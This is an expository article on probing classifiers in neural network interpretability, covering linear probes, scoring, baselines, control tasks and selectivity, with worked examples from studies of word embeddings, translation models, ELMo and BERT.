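# Probing classifiers as a method for reading neural representations

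## What a probe is and what its score measures

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts some property of an input from the numbers a larger neural network computes while processing that input. Researchers train the probe without changing the larger network. If the probe then predicts the property correctly for inputs outside its training data, the network's internal numbers carry information about that property. Researchers have used probes to look for parts of speech inside translation systems, object categories inside image classifiers and facts about countries inside word vectors. Probing is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. The procedure is simple, but it is harder to determine what a good score proves, and much of the literature on probing concerns that question.

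### The network and its activations

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, applies a simple fixed function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The multipliers in those sums are the network's weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's final output fits its task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. To probe the network, the researcher freezes it, meaning its weights no longer change.

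An input's activation, or representation, at a layer is the list of numbers that the layer computes for that input. A list of d numbers is a vector, which one can picture as a point in d-dimensional space. In the studies below, d ranges from ten to about two thousand.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model starts with one vector per token, and its layers update that vector using the earlier text. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. Each token therefore has a different activation at every layer, and the researcher has to choose which activation to probe.

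The labels come from the probing dataset. For a part-of-speech probe, Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, use the sentence "The cat meows for dinner", whose five tokens are labeled determiner, noun, verb, preposition and noun. The researcher runs many such sentences through the frozen network, saves each token's vector at the chosen layer and pairs it with its label. The network isn't needed after that, which saves time. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, processed about 100 images a second when they ran their full image network, and about 6,000 when they read stored activations from disk.

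### Training and scoring a linear probe

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and adds a constant. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a token is a noun, it turns the result into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of the probe's weights (one for each entry of h), and b is the constant. The product w·h is the sum of each weight multiplied by its matching entry of h. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

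If an activation has only three entries, h = (1, 0.5, 1), and a probe has w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, the pairwise products are 2, −0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2. Adding b gives a score of 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe gives this token an 82% probability of being a noun. Researchers who want a yes-or-no answer usually set the threshold at 0.5, which corresponds to a score of zero. The points with a score of zero form a flat boundary through the space of activations, and training can only move and tilt that boundary.

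With more than two classes, the probe has one list of weights per class. Alain and Bengio write this as softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. For a numerical property such as a city's latitude, the researcher can leave out σ and use the weighted sum as the prediction.

Training consists in finding the w and b that make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The usual loss for a single example is the cross-entropy: −ln p if the true label is yes, −ln(1 − p) if it is no. In the worked example the loss is 0.20 if the token really is a noun and 1.70 if it is not, so a confident mistake costs far more than a confident success. Over n examples, with yᵢ = 1 for yes and 0 for no, the probe minimizes

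L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ(w₁² + … + w_d²)

The last term is the weight penalty (L2 regularization), and λ sets its strength. Without it, a probe with a thousand weights and a few hundred examples can easily fit chance patterns in those examples and fail on others. Alain and Bengio point out that fitting a linear classifier with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best one.

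Because a probe can fit accidents in its training data, researchers also divide the probing dataset into three parts. They use the training data to fit w and b, the validation data to compare settings such as different values of λ, and the test data, set aside until the end, to compute the score they report. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (2015), Gupta, Boleda and colleagues predicted facts about countries and cities from word vectors. They used 60% of the countries for training and 20% each for validation and testing. Because they divided the data by country, the probe had to predict every fact about a test country without having seen any fact about it. They also tried a weight penalty but dropped it because the probe did best on the validation data without one.

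The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test examples the probe labels correctly. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe gives a randomly picked yes-example a higher score than a randomly picked no-example. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it doesn't depend on a choice of cut-off. For numerical properties the usual measure is R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², where yᵢ is the true value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average, and it can fall below 0 on test data.

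Accuracy is misleading when one label is rare. Gupta and colleagues tested yes-or-no facts about cities, many of which concern membership in one particular county or district, where nearly every answer is no. A rule that always gives the most common answer had an accuracy of 0.97 there without using any information about the cities. They therefore also computed F-scores, which combine the share of the probe's yes-answers that are right with the share of true yes-cases it finds. For countries, the most-common-answer rule got an F-score of 0.13 and the probe got 0.51.

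### Where the method comes from

Neuroscientists were training classifiers on patterns of brain activity well before anyone trained them on word vectors, and *Probing artificial neural networks: insights from neuroscience* (2021) discusses the connection. A functional MRI scan measures blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, and older analyses averaged the signal over a whole region. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) describe an alternative called decoding, in which researchers treat each voxel as one dimension, train a linear classifier on part of the scans to tell which of two stimuli the person saw, and test it on the rest. Haxby and colleagues did an early version in 2001 by correlating activity patterns between two halves of their data. They could tell faces from other objects even after leaving out the area that neuroscientists regarded as the brain's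 face module. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* credits Kamitani and Tong with the first demonstration that a linear classifier can reveal more than the average signal does. A voxel in the primary visual cortex holds about 40,000 neurons that prefer different line orientations, so it would be expected to respond equally to all of them. But some voxels had a slight bias, and by combining many of these weak biases, Kamitani and Tong could decode which orientation a person was looking at.

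*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) names two papers from 2015 as perhaps the first in language research to fit the scheme. Both studied word embeddings, which assign each word a single vector learned from the contexts in which it occurs. One is the study of countries and cities by Gupta and colleagues. The other, *What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015), trained linear classifiers with a weight penalty to predict grammatical properties such as part of speech, case and tense in seven languages. Köhn chose linear classifiers partly because high accuracy would mean that the words of each class lie together in one convex region of the space. A year later, Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to the successive layers of image classifiers. They compared the probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once, and they blocked any training signal from flowing from the probes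 back into the network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, probe error fell from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last. Probes could also reveal faults. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that the bypassed half contributed nothing.

### What a score depends on

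Belinkov's article defines a notation for probing. An original model f, trained on an original dataset D_O, maps an input x to an output, and its activation at layer l is f_l(x). A probe g maps f_l(x) to a predicted property, and the probing dataset D_P pairs inputs with the true values of that property. In his example, f judges whether a text is positive or negative, and g predicts parts of speech from f's activations. The probe's performance is PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P). It depends on all four terms, so a different kind of probe or a larger probing dataset can raise the score without any change to f.

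A probe's score can't be judged high or low without something to compare it with, as Belinkov illustrates with a hypothetical performance of 87.8. Early studies therefore reported a floor and a ceiling. Köhn's floor was the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. His ceiling was the accuracy of giving each word its own most frequent class, because an embedding is the same in every sentence and a form like "put" can belong to different tenses. Gupta and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.90 for yes-or-no facts about countries, between a floor of 0.86 and a ceiling of 0.96. An accuracy of 87.8% would be less than two points above that floor, and nine points below the floor for their facts about cities. Later work added other comparisons, including networks with random weights and control tasks with random labels.

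### Four claims that a score is made to support

Even with a floor and a ceiling in place, researchers have drawn conclusions of very different strength from the same kind of number. Belinkov found them speaking of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without a definition. Most of what they meant falls under one of these claims, the weakest first:

1. The property is decodable: a probe of a stated kind predicts it from the activations of held-out inputs.
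2. The network encodes it: the activations vary with the property itself, because of what the network has learned.
3. It is easily accessible: a simple computation suffices to read it out.
4. The network uses it: changing this information in the activations changes the output.

A probing experiment directly measures whether a probe can decode a property from a representation. Showing that it can requires only clean test data and a score that exceeds the baseline by more than chance would produce. The result holds for the probe and dataset used.

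Concluding that a network encodes a property because a probe can decode it assumes that the probe's score comes from the network and from that property. Either part of this assumption can be wrong. The score may come from a confound, a feature that goes along with the label and that the probe may read in its place. Gupta and colleagues found that international calling codes were among the facts they could predict best. These codes follow geography, with those beginning with 2 in Africa and those beginning with 4 in western and northern Europe. A probe that finds a country's location in its vector can therefore do well on calling codes even if the vector holds nothing about telephones. The countries' numeric ISO codes, which are assigned roughly by alphabet, came out worse than the floor. The score may also not come from the network, either because the probe has memorized its training labels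 or because the network's training made no difference. Alain and Bengio saw the latter in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Before any training, with all weights random, the error of their probes already fell from 8% to 2% along the layers.

Calling information easily accessible requires a standard of ease, and a linear probe's standard is whether a linear classifier can use the information. Alain and Bengio distinguish this ease of use from the amount of information. No layer can add information about the correct label, since it works only with what the previous layer passes on. Formally, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Their probes still did better at deeper layers, because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use. They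 compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw code. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would warn a person in time. In their ResNet-50 experiment, they averaged each channel of the image over its whole area, so the deepest probes received 2,048 numbers and the shallowest 256. The larger inputs may have helped the deeper probes, but they do not account for the whole improvement, because the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six blocks that all supplied 1,024 numbers.

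Whether a weighted sum is the right standard depends on what is supposed to read the representation. Davies and Khakzar report the usual argument for it, which is that a classifier's last step is linear, so its final layer has to make the classes linearly separable. This is convincing for the last layer and for the labels the network was trained on. But earlier layers feed into further nonlinear computation, which may use information that no linear probe can find. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a property is absent, although some early authors interpreted low scores as a sign of absence.

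Most readers care about whether the network uses the information a probe finds, and this is the claim that the probe's score supports least. It requires the further assumption that the network's later layers draw on the same information as the probe, and that the output depends on it. Probing doesn't test this assumption because, as Belinkov observes, the researcher trains the probe in a separate step that doesn't involve the network's own task. The same problem arises in neuroscience, where Ritchie and colleagues use the term "decoder's dictum" for the inference that if information can be decoded from brain activity, the brain represents it. They argue that this is false, because an internal state represents something only if it carries the information and also plays a role in the system because of it. Davies and Khakzar describe a much looser assumption behind probing, that a model represents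 a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. Much of the disagreement about what probes show arises because writers use "represent" in these two different senses.

In the visual cortex, the information a classifier can decode can differ greatly from the information the brain uses. Most cells in the area MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, yet classifiers decode motion more reliably from the primary visual cortex. Ritchie and colleagues cite work that attributes this to a response bash found in the early visual areas but not in MT+. A linear classifier will exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Researchers who study artificial networks have an advantage because they can change the activations. To test whether a network uses the information that a probe found, they erase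 or alter that information and check whether the network's output changes.

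## Probing in language research, from diagnostic classifiers to BERT

Between 2016 and 2020, language researchers made probing a standard method. They applied it first to recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update a vector after each word, and then to BERT, a transformer network that Google released in 2018. Much larger models have since replaced these networks, but the studies set the habits of the field, including that of saying loosely that a network "encodes" a linguistic property.

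### Length and order in sentence embeddings

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) explained what they meant by "encode". If a researcher cannot train a classifier to predict a property from a sentence's vector, the vector doesn't encode that property, or at least not in a useful way. They also relied on the converse, that the vector encodes the property if a researcher can train such a classifier.

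"Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks" studied two kinds of sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole sentences. The simpler kind was the average of the sentence's word vectors. The other came from an autoencoder, in which one recurrent network compresses the sentence into a vector and a second is trained to reconstruct the sentence from it. The probes had one hidden layer and were trained on examples from 150,000 Wikipedia sentences. One probe predicted which of eight ranges the sentence's length fell into, another predicted whether a given word occurred in the sentence, and a third predicted which of two given words came first.

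The autoencoder's vectors reached accuracies of 82% to 87% on length and up to 91% on word order. More surprisingly, the averaged word vectors reached 45% to 65% on length, where always guessing the most common range gives 20%, and 70% on word order, where guessing gives 50%. An average is the same whatever order the words come in, so it can't contain their order. To find the source of the 70%, Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and gave the probe only the two word vectors. Accuracy fell by only about three points, so the probe had mostly learned which English words tend to come before which others. When they shuffled the words of every sentence, accuracy fell to chance.

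Probes can predict sentence length from averaged word vectors for a different reason. Suppose the entries of word vectors vary independently around zero with variance v. The average of n such vectors then has entries with variance v/n, and its expected squared norm (its squared geometric length) is dv/n in d dimensions. Longer sentences therefore tend to have averages closer to zero, and a probe can use this to predict sentence length. Replacing every word with a random one barely lowered the accuracy, which fits this account. So the averages carry information about length, but only as a by-product of averaging. If "encodes" only means that a probe succeeds, the term covers this case, the word-order case and the autoencoder.

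### Word structure in translation models

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, used a probe's accuracy as a proxy for the quality of a representation. They trained two-layer recurrent translation networks on TED talks, froze them and trained probes with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech. On the Arabic-to-English network, the probe was 80.3% accurate when the network received one vector per whole word, and 93.7% accurate when it built its word vectors from letters. In the Arabic-to-Hebrew network, using letters improved accuracy by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points on words absent from the training data. This makes sense for Arabic, which marks definite nouns with a prefix and many plurals with a suffix.

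The first layer gave better part-of-speech predictions than the second in every language pair, although adding the second layer improved the translations. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that lower layers represent word structure while higher layers represent more about meaning. Their experiments support only the claim about lower layers, because they didn't probe for meaning, and the second layer's lower part-of-speech accuracy doesn't show what that layer represents instead.

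They also found that a network can be very good at its own task and still do poorly when probed. A network trained to copy Arabic sentences did so almost perfectly, yet its vectors were worse for predicting parts of speech than those of the translation networks. Adi and colleagues had seen something similar when they enlarged their autoencoder's vectors from 750 to 1,000 entries. The autoencoder reproduced sentences better, but the probe for word content did worse. They suspected that the network that rebuilt sentences from the vectors had become good enough at producing plausible sentences that it relied less on the vectors.

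### Testing rival hypotheses with diagnostic classifiers

A probe can say more about a network's workings if the researcher first decides what different procedures would have to keep in memory. This was the idea of Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They trained recurrent networks to solve bracketed sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), reading one symbol at a time, and compared two ways of doing it:

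- The recursive strategy solves each bracket separately and stores the unfinished outer results. After reading the 3, it holds −1, the value of the innermost bracket.
- The cumulative strategy keeps a running total of the whole expression and remembers whether to add or subtract the next number. After reading the 3, it holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

The cumulative and recursive calculations both end at −1, so they differ only in their intermediate values. Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict these values at every step from the 15 numbers in the network's hidden layer. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated with the cumulative values at 0.95 and with the recursive values at 0.52. Another probe predicted whether the network should currently be adding or subtracting, with 0.93 accuracy.

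Because both probes are linear and read the same activations, this comparison is more informative than a single high score. It still doesn't prove that the network follows the cumulative strategy, since a linear probe could miss recursive values stored in a nonlinear form. The cumulative probe also did badly on expressions whose brackets nest to the right and excellently on left-nested ones. Right-nested expressions should be easy for a network using the cumulative strategy, because all their brackets close at the end and it would never have to recall an earlier sign. The predicted values also changed smoothly, while the cumulative total changes in jumps. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network only roughly approximates the cumulative strategy.

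### Ten tasks for sentence embeddings

In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built a larger set of tests and tried to remove the shortcuts. Each of their ten tasks had 100,000 training sentences and balanced classes. For the tasks on tense and grammatical number, no target word appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorizing that "announced" is past tense. They also sampled sentences so that the depth of the syntax tree wasn't correlated with sentence length.

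The table gives accuracies in percent for averaged word vectors and for a recurrent network, first with random weights and then after training to translate English into French. The network reads the sentence in both directions and keeps the largest value in each dimension. The ceiling is an estimate of the best achievable score.

| Task | Most common class | Averaged word vectors | Untrained network | Translation network | Ceiling |
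|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Depth of syntax tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| Top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Two adjacent words swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Tense of main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Number of subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
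| Number of object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| One word replaced | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Two clauses swapped | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

A score of 89.5% for tense is weak evidence of grammatical knowledge, because averaged word vectors get 89.1%. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the sentences. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most of the other verbs, so a probe could succeed without finding the main verb. The averaged vectors scored at or near chance on swapped words, replaced words and swapped clauses, so success on those tasks requires more than a bag of words. But the untrained network detected replaced words as well as the trained one did, so the score on that task reflects the network's architecture and the word vectors it starts from.

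Some scores exceed the ceiling because the labels came from an automatic parser. The ceiling for tense is the share of 200 parsed sentences that a linguist judged correct. Unless that estimate is too low, a probe that scores higher must be reproducing some of the parser's mistakes.

Conneau and colleagues also compared probe scores with performance on practical tasks such as judging a review's sentiment. Across more than 40 embeddings, higher word-content scores correlated with better performance on all of the practical tasks, but higher sentence-length scores correlated with worse performance on most of them. A high probe score therefore does not always indicate a good representation.

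### Edge probing

A single vector per sentence makes it hard to say where information is located. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, therefore probed the words and phrases inside a sentence with a method they called edge probing. It casts different linguistic tasks in one format: given one or two spans of text, predict a label. If the spans are "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", the label states that the ice cream is the thing eaten. The procedure has these steps:

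1. The frozen network processes the whole sentence and produces an activation for every token at every layer.
2. For each token i, the probe mixes the layers into one vector, hᵢ = γ Σ s⁽ˡ⁾ hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾, where hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation at layer l. The weights s⁽ˡ⁾ are positive and sum to 1, and the probe learns them and the scale γ for each task.
3. The probe pools the tokens of each span into one vector, a weighted average whose weights it also learns.
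4. It joins the span vectors and passes them through a small nonlinear network that outputs a probability for each label.
5. The researchers train the same kind of probe on the network's context-free embeddings and compare the scores.

The probe has no access to tokens outside the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from the network's activations. The comparison in step 5 then separates the effect of context from that of the words alone. With ELMo, a recurrent language model, context raised the F-score for grammatical relations between words from 80.4 to 93.9. For one dataset of finer semantic properties, such as whether a participant was aware of the event, context raised it only from 82.1 to 83.1. Tenney and colleagues concluded that these networks encode syntax more than higher-level meaning.

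Giving the baseline probe one neighboring word on each side closed 72% of its gap to ELMo, so ELMo's advantage came largely from nearby words. ELMo was still much better at linking distant words. Its largest gain, 22 points, was on relations such as cause and effect, which should require an understanding of meaning. But a baseline that also received an unordered list of the sentence's words achieved more than 70% of that gain, since a word like "caused" often identifies the relation.

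BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, scored higher still. Its larger version reached 91.4 on coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, compared with 84.0 for ELMo. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) tested linear probes on such networks across seventeen tasks. The probes were competitive with the best specialized systems on many tasks, but they failed on those that need fine-grained knowledge, such as identifying the parts joined by "and".

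### The pipeline claim

Before networks like BERT, language software often worked as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles) and resolved coreference. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, argued that BERT's layers represent these steps in the same order. Their argument runs as follows:

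1. Edge probes on a frozen network show what information its layers hold.
2. If a probe gives a layer a high mixing weight, that layer holds more of the information for the task.
3. If adding a layer raises the probe's score, that layer makes more examples solvable.
4. Measured in both ways, the tasks come in the order of the old pipeline.

The center of gravity, Σ l·s⁽ˡ⁾, is based on the second premise and averages the layer numbers using the mixing weights. For the third premise, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ⁽ˡ⁾ is the gain in score from adding layer l, the expected layer is Σ l·Δ⁽ˡ⁾ / Σ Δ⁽ˡ⁾, summed from layer 1 upward. It approximates the layer at which the probe first gets an example right, excluding examples it already gets right from the context-free embeddings alone.

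If a toy network with layers 0 to 3 has mixing weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the center of gravity is (0 × 0.1) + (1 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.6) + (3 × 0.1) = 1.7. If the successive probes score 80, 88, 92 and 92, the gains are 8, 4 and 0, and the expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 0)/12, or about 1.3.

In the 24-layer BERT, both measures put parts of speech first, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version gave the same general order. But for many tasks the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since a probe can label many easy examples correctly from shallow statistics. This weakens the third premise, because a task's expected layer then depends on how many easy examples its dataset contains as well as on where the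 network does the relevant processing. For example, the paper's summary places named entities after parsing, but the probe got many of them right at layer 1, which gives the task a low expected layer.

A center of gravity near layer 12 can mean either that the information is concentrated in the middle of the network or that it isn't concentrated anywhere. Uniform mixing weights over layers 0 to 24 have their center at layer 12, and the weights for some semantic tasks were nearly uniform.

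The average order, even if correct, doesn't show that BERT works like a pipeline, in which each step uses the result of the one before. Individual sentences often didn't follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probe first labeled Toronto as a place and switched to an organization, the sports team, only after the semantic role had become clear. Tenney and colleagues warn that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used". Later researchers tried to find out by erasing properties from BERT's layers.

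It is also unclear how far results from one copy of BERT apply to another. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) compared 25 BERTs that differed only in the random seed used for training. After alignment, the distance between their activations was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6, but rose from 0.03 to over 0.06 in layers 7 to 12. Claims about the upper layers, where semantic roles and coreference appear in the pipeline account, therefore most need checking on several copies.

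Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, used a probe called GridLoc that took account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layer depth. They found other regularities that were stronger than those tied to depth, and concluded that depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works.

*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT. According to the survey, BERT clearly works remarkably well, but the reasons are much less clear. The procedure of these early studies is still in use, while their picture of BERT as a pipeline has held up less well. Researchers still freeze the network and compare the probe with a simpler baseline. They also still test one layer after another, though often just to find the layer where a probe works best.

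## Baselines, control tasks and selectivity

A probe can predict a property accurately even if the network has not computed that property. The probe may learn the task from its own training data and use the activations only to tell words apart. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe (one that can learn a wide range of input-output rules) can learn any task from them, given enough data. To estimate how much of a score comes from the probe's own learning, researchers compare it with the score of a probe trained on a simpler representation or on meaningless labels.

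### From the majority class to an untrained network

The simplest baseline is to always guess the most common label, but beating it proves little. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes to predict from the beginning of a sentence whether its verb would be singular or plural. Always guessing the more common answer was right 66.9% of the time. A rule that used only the last token before the verb, predicting whichever answer had most often followed that token in the training data, was right 84.7% of the time. A probe with 84% accuracy would beat the first baseline by about 17 points, but this would not show that it used any information about the sentence's subject.

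To measure how well labels can be predicted from the words alone, researchers use context-free embeddings or a rule that gives each word its most frequent label. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used both on newspaper text. The rule got 89.9% of the part-of-speech tags right, and probes given only a random, untrained vector for each word also got about 90%. Those vectors differ from word to word but contain no grammatical information, so the probes must have learned each word's usual tag from the labels.

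An untrained network is a harder baseline to beat because, even with random weights, it combines information from different words in a sentence. Zhang and Bowman compared untrained recurrent networks with networks trained on translation, language modeling and two other tasks. Their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted either parts of speech or supertags, a set of 1,327 finer labels for how a word combines with its neighbors. The table gives the percent accuracy for the better of each network's two recurrent layers.

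| | Part of speech, all labels | Part of speech, 1% of labels | Supertags, all labels | Supertags, 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag of each word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained network | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Best trained network | 97.0 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

With all the labels, training the network added only 3.2 points to part-of-speech accuracy. With 1% of the labels, it added 20.3 points, and the untrained network fell below the word-by-word rule. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe could identify neighboring words from the untrained activations and memorize which combinations of words went with which tags, which requires many examples. To test this, they trained probes to predict the identity of a nearby word from an activation, and the untrained networks beat every trained one. Because the trained networks preserved the exact words less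 well, their advantage in tagging is unlikely to have come from memorized word combinations.

The untrained network also casts doubt on a conclusion from the translation studies. Belinkov and colleagues had found more part-of-speech information in the first layer of their networks than in the second, and took this as a sign of what each layer had learned. Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks had the same pattern, with 93.8% in the first layer and 90.3% in the second, so the architecture alone can produce it.

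Belinkov lists three options for the upper bound: an estimate of human performance, the best published result, and a model trained to predict the property directly from the text instead of from frozen activations. Even a perfect score is a useful bound. On part of speech, the untrained network scored 6.2 points below perfect, and the best trained network made up just over half of that difference.

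### How a control task works

An untrained network changes the representation and keeps the labels. Hewitt and Liang did the reverse. They kept the representation and replaced the labels with random ones that a probe can learn only by memorizing. Their control task depends on the difference between a word type, such as "run", and the separate occurrences of that word in a text. The procedure for parts of speech is as follows:

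1. Take the labels of the real task, in this case 45 part-of-speech tags.
2. Draw one tag at random for each word type in the vocabulary. Hewitt and Liang drew common tags more often than rare ones, to match the real task.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that same tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with these new labels, and test it on held-out sentences.
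5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Two short sentences show how the labels differ:

| Sentence | Real tags | Control tags |
|---|---|---|
| They run the shop | pronoun, verb, determiner, noun | noun, adjective, verb, adverb |
| Sue hated the run | noun, verb, determiner, noun | determiner, noun, verb, adjective |

The real tag of "run" is verb in some sentences and noun in others, but its control tag is always "adjective". Grammar doesn't help predict the control tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag.

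If the first sentence is the training data and the second is the test, a probe that has memorized the training data tags "the" and "run" correctly but can only guess the tags of "Sue" and "hated", which don't occur in the training data. In general, the best possible control accuracy is s + (1 − s)c, where s is the share of test tokens whose word type occurs in the training data and c is the accuracy of guessing. Here s is 0.5, so if c is 0.1, the best possible control accuracy is 0.55.

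A control task can measure how well a probe memorizes because each word keeps its random label. Researchers often shuffle the labels of individual examples instead. When *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for three-class probes, accuracy fell from between 0.69 and 0.91 to an average of 0.332, which is chance. Shuffling is a good check that no information leaks from the training data into the test data, but it doesn't measure memorization. Nothing a probe memorizes about one shuffled example applies to another, so even the most expressive probe would score at chance.

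Some adaptations of control tasks don't measure a probe's ability to memorize. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned each question in a visual test a fixed random answer from four options, and interpreted a selectivity above 25 points as evidence that the real score was not an artifact of the probe. If no question appears in both the training and test data, memorized answers don't help at test time, so control accuracy stays near chance and selectivity is roughly the real accuracy minus chance.

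### Selective and unselective probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested their method on the first recurrent layer of ELMo. These are their results for parts of speech, in percent:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
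| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real task, the large nonlinear probe beats the linear probe by only 0.1 point. This gap is no evidence of nonlinear information in ELMo, because the nonlinear probe also memorized random tags for most of the vocabulary and could have learned much of the real task in the same way. The linear probe also memorized a lot for a model that only computes a weighted sum, scoring 71.2% on the random tags.

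Dropout, which randomly sets some of the probe's inputs and hidden values to zero during training, was the usual way to keep probes simple. It made the linear probe somewhat more selective but the nonlinear ones slightly less so, and Hewitt and Liang found no consistent benefit at other dropout rates. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and lowered accuracy by 0.1 point. A weight penalty could also help. So could a smaller training set, because the probe needed fewer examples to learn parts of speech than to memorize random tags.

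The second task was to find the word that each word depends on in the sentence's syntax tree. For the control version, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words by multiplying their activations through a matrix of weights, was 89.0% accurate on the real task and 82.4% on the control task, so its selectivity was 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, which is the figure in its table for the same probe with dropout.) A probe with one hidden layer was 92.3% accurate on the real task, but its selectivity was −0.7. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers was the most accurate. They concluded that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about syntax trees, so the most selective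 probe isn't always the right one.

The nonlinear probe was better than the linear one at telling adjectives from nouns, but it more often labeled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, when it is part of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize, but did not test, that the nonlinear probe combined a sign of plurality with a sign of being a name, and so made a distinction that might not be present in ELMo's representations.

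### Comparing layers

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. Earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first recurrent layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang confirmed this with a linear probe, which was 97.2% accurate on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. They explain that the first layer is closer to the word embeddings, so the probe can more easily identify each word and assign its usual tag. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe's slightly lower accuracy there may reflect more information about parts of speech themselves.

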